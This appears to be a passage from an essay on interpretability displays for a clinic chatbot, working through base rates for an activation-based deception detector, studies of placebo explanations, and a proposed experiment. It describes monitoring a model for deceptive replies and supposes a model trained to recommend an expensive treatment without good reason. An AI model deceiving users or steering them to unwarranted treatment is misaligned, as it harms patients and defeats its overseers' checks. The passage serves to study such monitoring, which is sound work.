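Suppose the clinic adds an alarm that looks for signs of deception in the chatbot's activations. One reply in 1,000 is deceptive. The detector catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones, which sounds very good. Over 100,000 replies, the results would be:

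| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest replies | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All replies | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is the number of deceptive replies with an alarm divided by the number of all replies with an alarm:

95 ÷ 2,093 ≈ 4.5 per cent

So only about one alarm in 22 is real, because honest replies are so common that the 2 per cent of them that set off the alarm far outnumber the 95 per cent of deceptive replies that do. A nurse who reads "95% accurate" beside an alarm could easily believe that the reply is almost certainly deceptive.

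The same detector would look much better in a laboratory, because researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of good and bad examples. With 100 of each, it would raise 95 real alarms and 2 false ones, so 98 per cent of its alarms would be real. A developer could report that figure accurately, and the clinic could still find that more than 95 per cent of the alarms it received were false.

Replies that trigger the alarm are still worth checking, because about 45 in 1,000 of them are deceptive, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all replies. But a clinic that sends 5,000 replies a day would get about 105 alarms, about five of them real. If each takes three minutes to check, the nurse will spend more than five hours a day on them, and may well stop checking carefully long before the end.

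Catching more deceptive replies would barely help with this, because even if the detector caught every one, only 4.8 per cent of alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the clinic would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. It could also run a second check on flagged replies. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 69 per cent of the replies that failed both would be deceptive. But two probes that read the same activations are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so a different kind of check, such as a second model that compares the advice with the patient's message, would be better.

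The screen should tell the nurse how often alarms like this one are real, what set it off and what to do next. For example:

*Flagged for review. About 1 in 22 flags is a real problem. This reply's activations resemble those from test replies that withheld information. Compare the advice with the patient's message before sending.*

This wording is longer than "Deception detected", but the short version would be wrong 21 times out of 22. It would also imply that the chatbot had a motive, although the software measured only a resemblance. If the detector gives a score, the clinic could put the highest-scoring replies at the top of the queue and report a separate rate for each range of scores.

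The figure of 1 in 22 depends on how common deception is, so the clinic can't copy it from the developer. If one reply in 100 were deceptive, about a third of alarms would be real. The clinic could estimate its own figure by recording what reviewers find, and update it when the model changes. It would also need to check some unflagged replies occasionally, because reviewers who see only flagged replies can't discover what the detector misses.

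When there is no alarm, the screen shouldn't display a green tick or the word "safe". "No deception flag" would be more accurate, because the detector checks only for deception. By the figures above, only about one unflagged reply in 20,000 would be deceptive, but a reply would also go unflagged if the chatbot had overlooked a blood clot by mistake.

### Displays with meaningless readings

People can find a display convincing even when it contains no information. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) gave 12 people a version of the E-meter that moved its needle at random as they wrote. Each word of more than four letters moved the needle slightly up or down, with a small bias that made it drift in one direction. The median participant rated its accuracy 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

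Several people had tested the meter by typing happy or sad words, but they tended to remember the accurate readings and excuse the inaccurate ones. One explained a poor reading by saying, "I did not give it enough to work with." Three wrote as though the meter might have detected their real feelings behind the words. The sample is tiny and includes four of the researchers' acquaintances, but the runner could plausibly do the same with a random personality chart.

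Empty explanations can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), 30 people used an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Some received real explanations, some received empty ones, such as a request for her age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account", and the rest received none. Both groups that received explanations generally reported more trust than the group that did not. Four out of ten people in each of these two groups chose the salad that the app recommended, while nobody did so without an explanation.

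Believing that an AI is helping can also change how people judge themselves. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) found that people expected to do better at word puzzles when they thought an AI was adapting the task to them, although no AI was involved. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI even after the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. A disclaimer under a chart may therefore have less effect than intended.

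Meaningless displays don't always impress people. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested a system that sorted images and explained its choices. When the explanations made little sense to humans, people significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. This may be because participants could check the explanations against a picture in front of them, which they couldn't do with a claim like "the algorithm takes them into account". Readings of a model's activations are also very hard for a user to check.

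Most experiments on displays of internals have compared people who see a display with people who don't. That comparison can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of having something scientific-looking on the screen. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a placebo group, as in drug trials.

### A test of the display itself

An experiment could separate these effects by having people read the same recorded chatbot conversations with different panels beside them. Using recordings instead of live conversations would allow the readings to be identical across groups.

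| Group | Readings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental wording | Real | "The chatbot believes the user is an older adult" |
| Computational wording | The same real readings | "Age classifier output: older adult" |
| Placebo | Readings from unrelated conversations | "Age classifier output: adolescent" |
| No display | None | – |

The placebo readings should come from other real conversations, because random numbers might vary enough for people to notice. They should also use the computational wording, so that the placebo group and the computational group differ only in the values they see. Since participants would be judging recordings, no patient would depend on a fake display, and the researchers could explain the deception afterwards.

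Some of the chatbot's replies would be bad. In a few, the problem would be visible in the text, as with the swollen calf. Others would come from a model trained to recommend an expensive treatment without good reason, so the best clue might be in its activations. Before the experiment, clinicians who had not seen any display would decide which advice was sound. This would avoid a weakness of the personality-chart studies, where the numbers on the chart also served as the correct answers.

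The experiment would need four measures:

- **Unease.** Participants would rate how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, as Gray and Wegner's participants did.
- **Mind attribution.** They would rate the chatbot on the ten capacities that Chen, Kim and colleagues used in their second experiment, five of them cognitive and five emotional.
- **Calibration.** For each reply, they would estimate the chance that the advice was sound. The researchers would compare these estimates with the clinicians' verdicts, using the Brier score.
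- **Error detection.** They would approve or reject each reply. The researchers would count rejected bad replies and rejected good replies separately, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

A few comprehension questions would also help. If the computational wording led people to attribute less of a mind to the system, that might be because they understood the wording or because they gave up reading it.

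Comparing the two wordings would answer the question that Huang and colleagues left open. Comparing the computational and placebo groups would show whether the readings themselves help people catch errors. The display would be reassuring people without informing them if both groups trusted the chatbot more than people with no display did, but caught no more of its mistakes.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose they choose a Cohen's d of 0.46, which is about the size of the effects of Cox's "thinking" panel. They also want 80 per cent power, meaning that if the true difference is this large, they will have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant result. For two groups and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the approximate formula is:

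people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With d = 0.46:

2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.46² = 15.68 ÷ 0.2116 ≈ 74

Rounding up slightly gives about 75 people per group, or 300 for all four. Hou and colleagues excluded about 9 per cent of responses because people failed a reading test, so recruiting at least 330 would be sensible.

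Testing four measures also gives each comparison four chances of a false positive. If the researchers made the significance threshold four times stricter to correct for this, they would need about 106 people per group. They could instead choose one main measure for each comparison in advance, such as mind attribution for the wording comparison and error detection for the placebo comparison.

Even then, a result of "no significant difference" would be hard to interpret, because the effect of changing a few words may be much smaller than 0.46. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people required, so reliably detecting a d of 0.23 would require nearly 300 people in each group.
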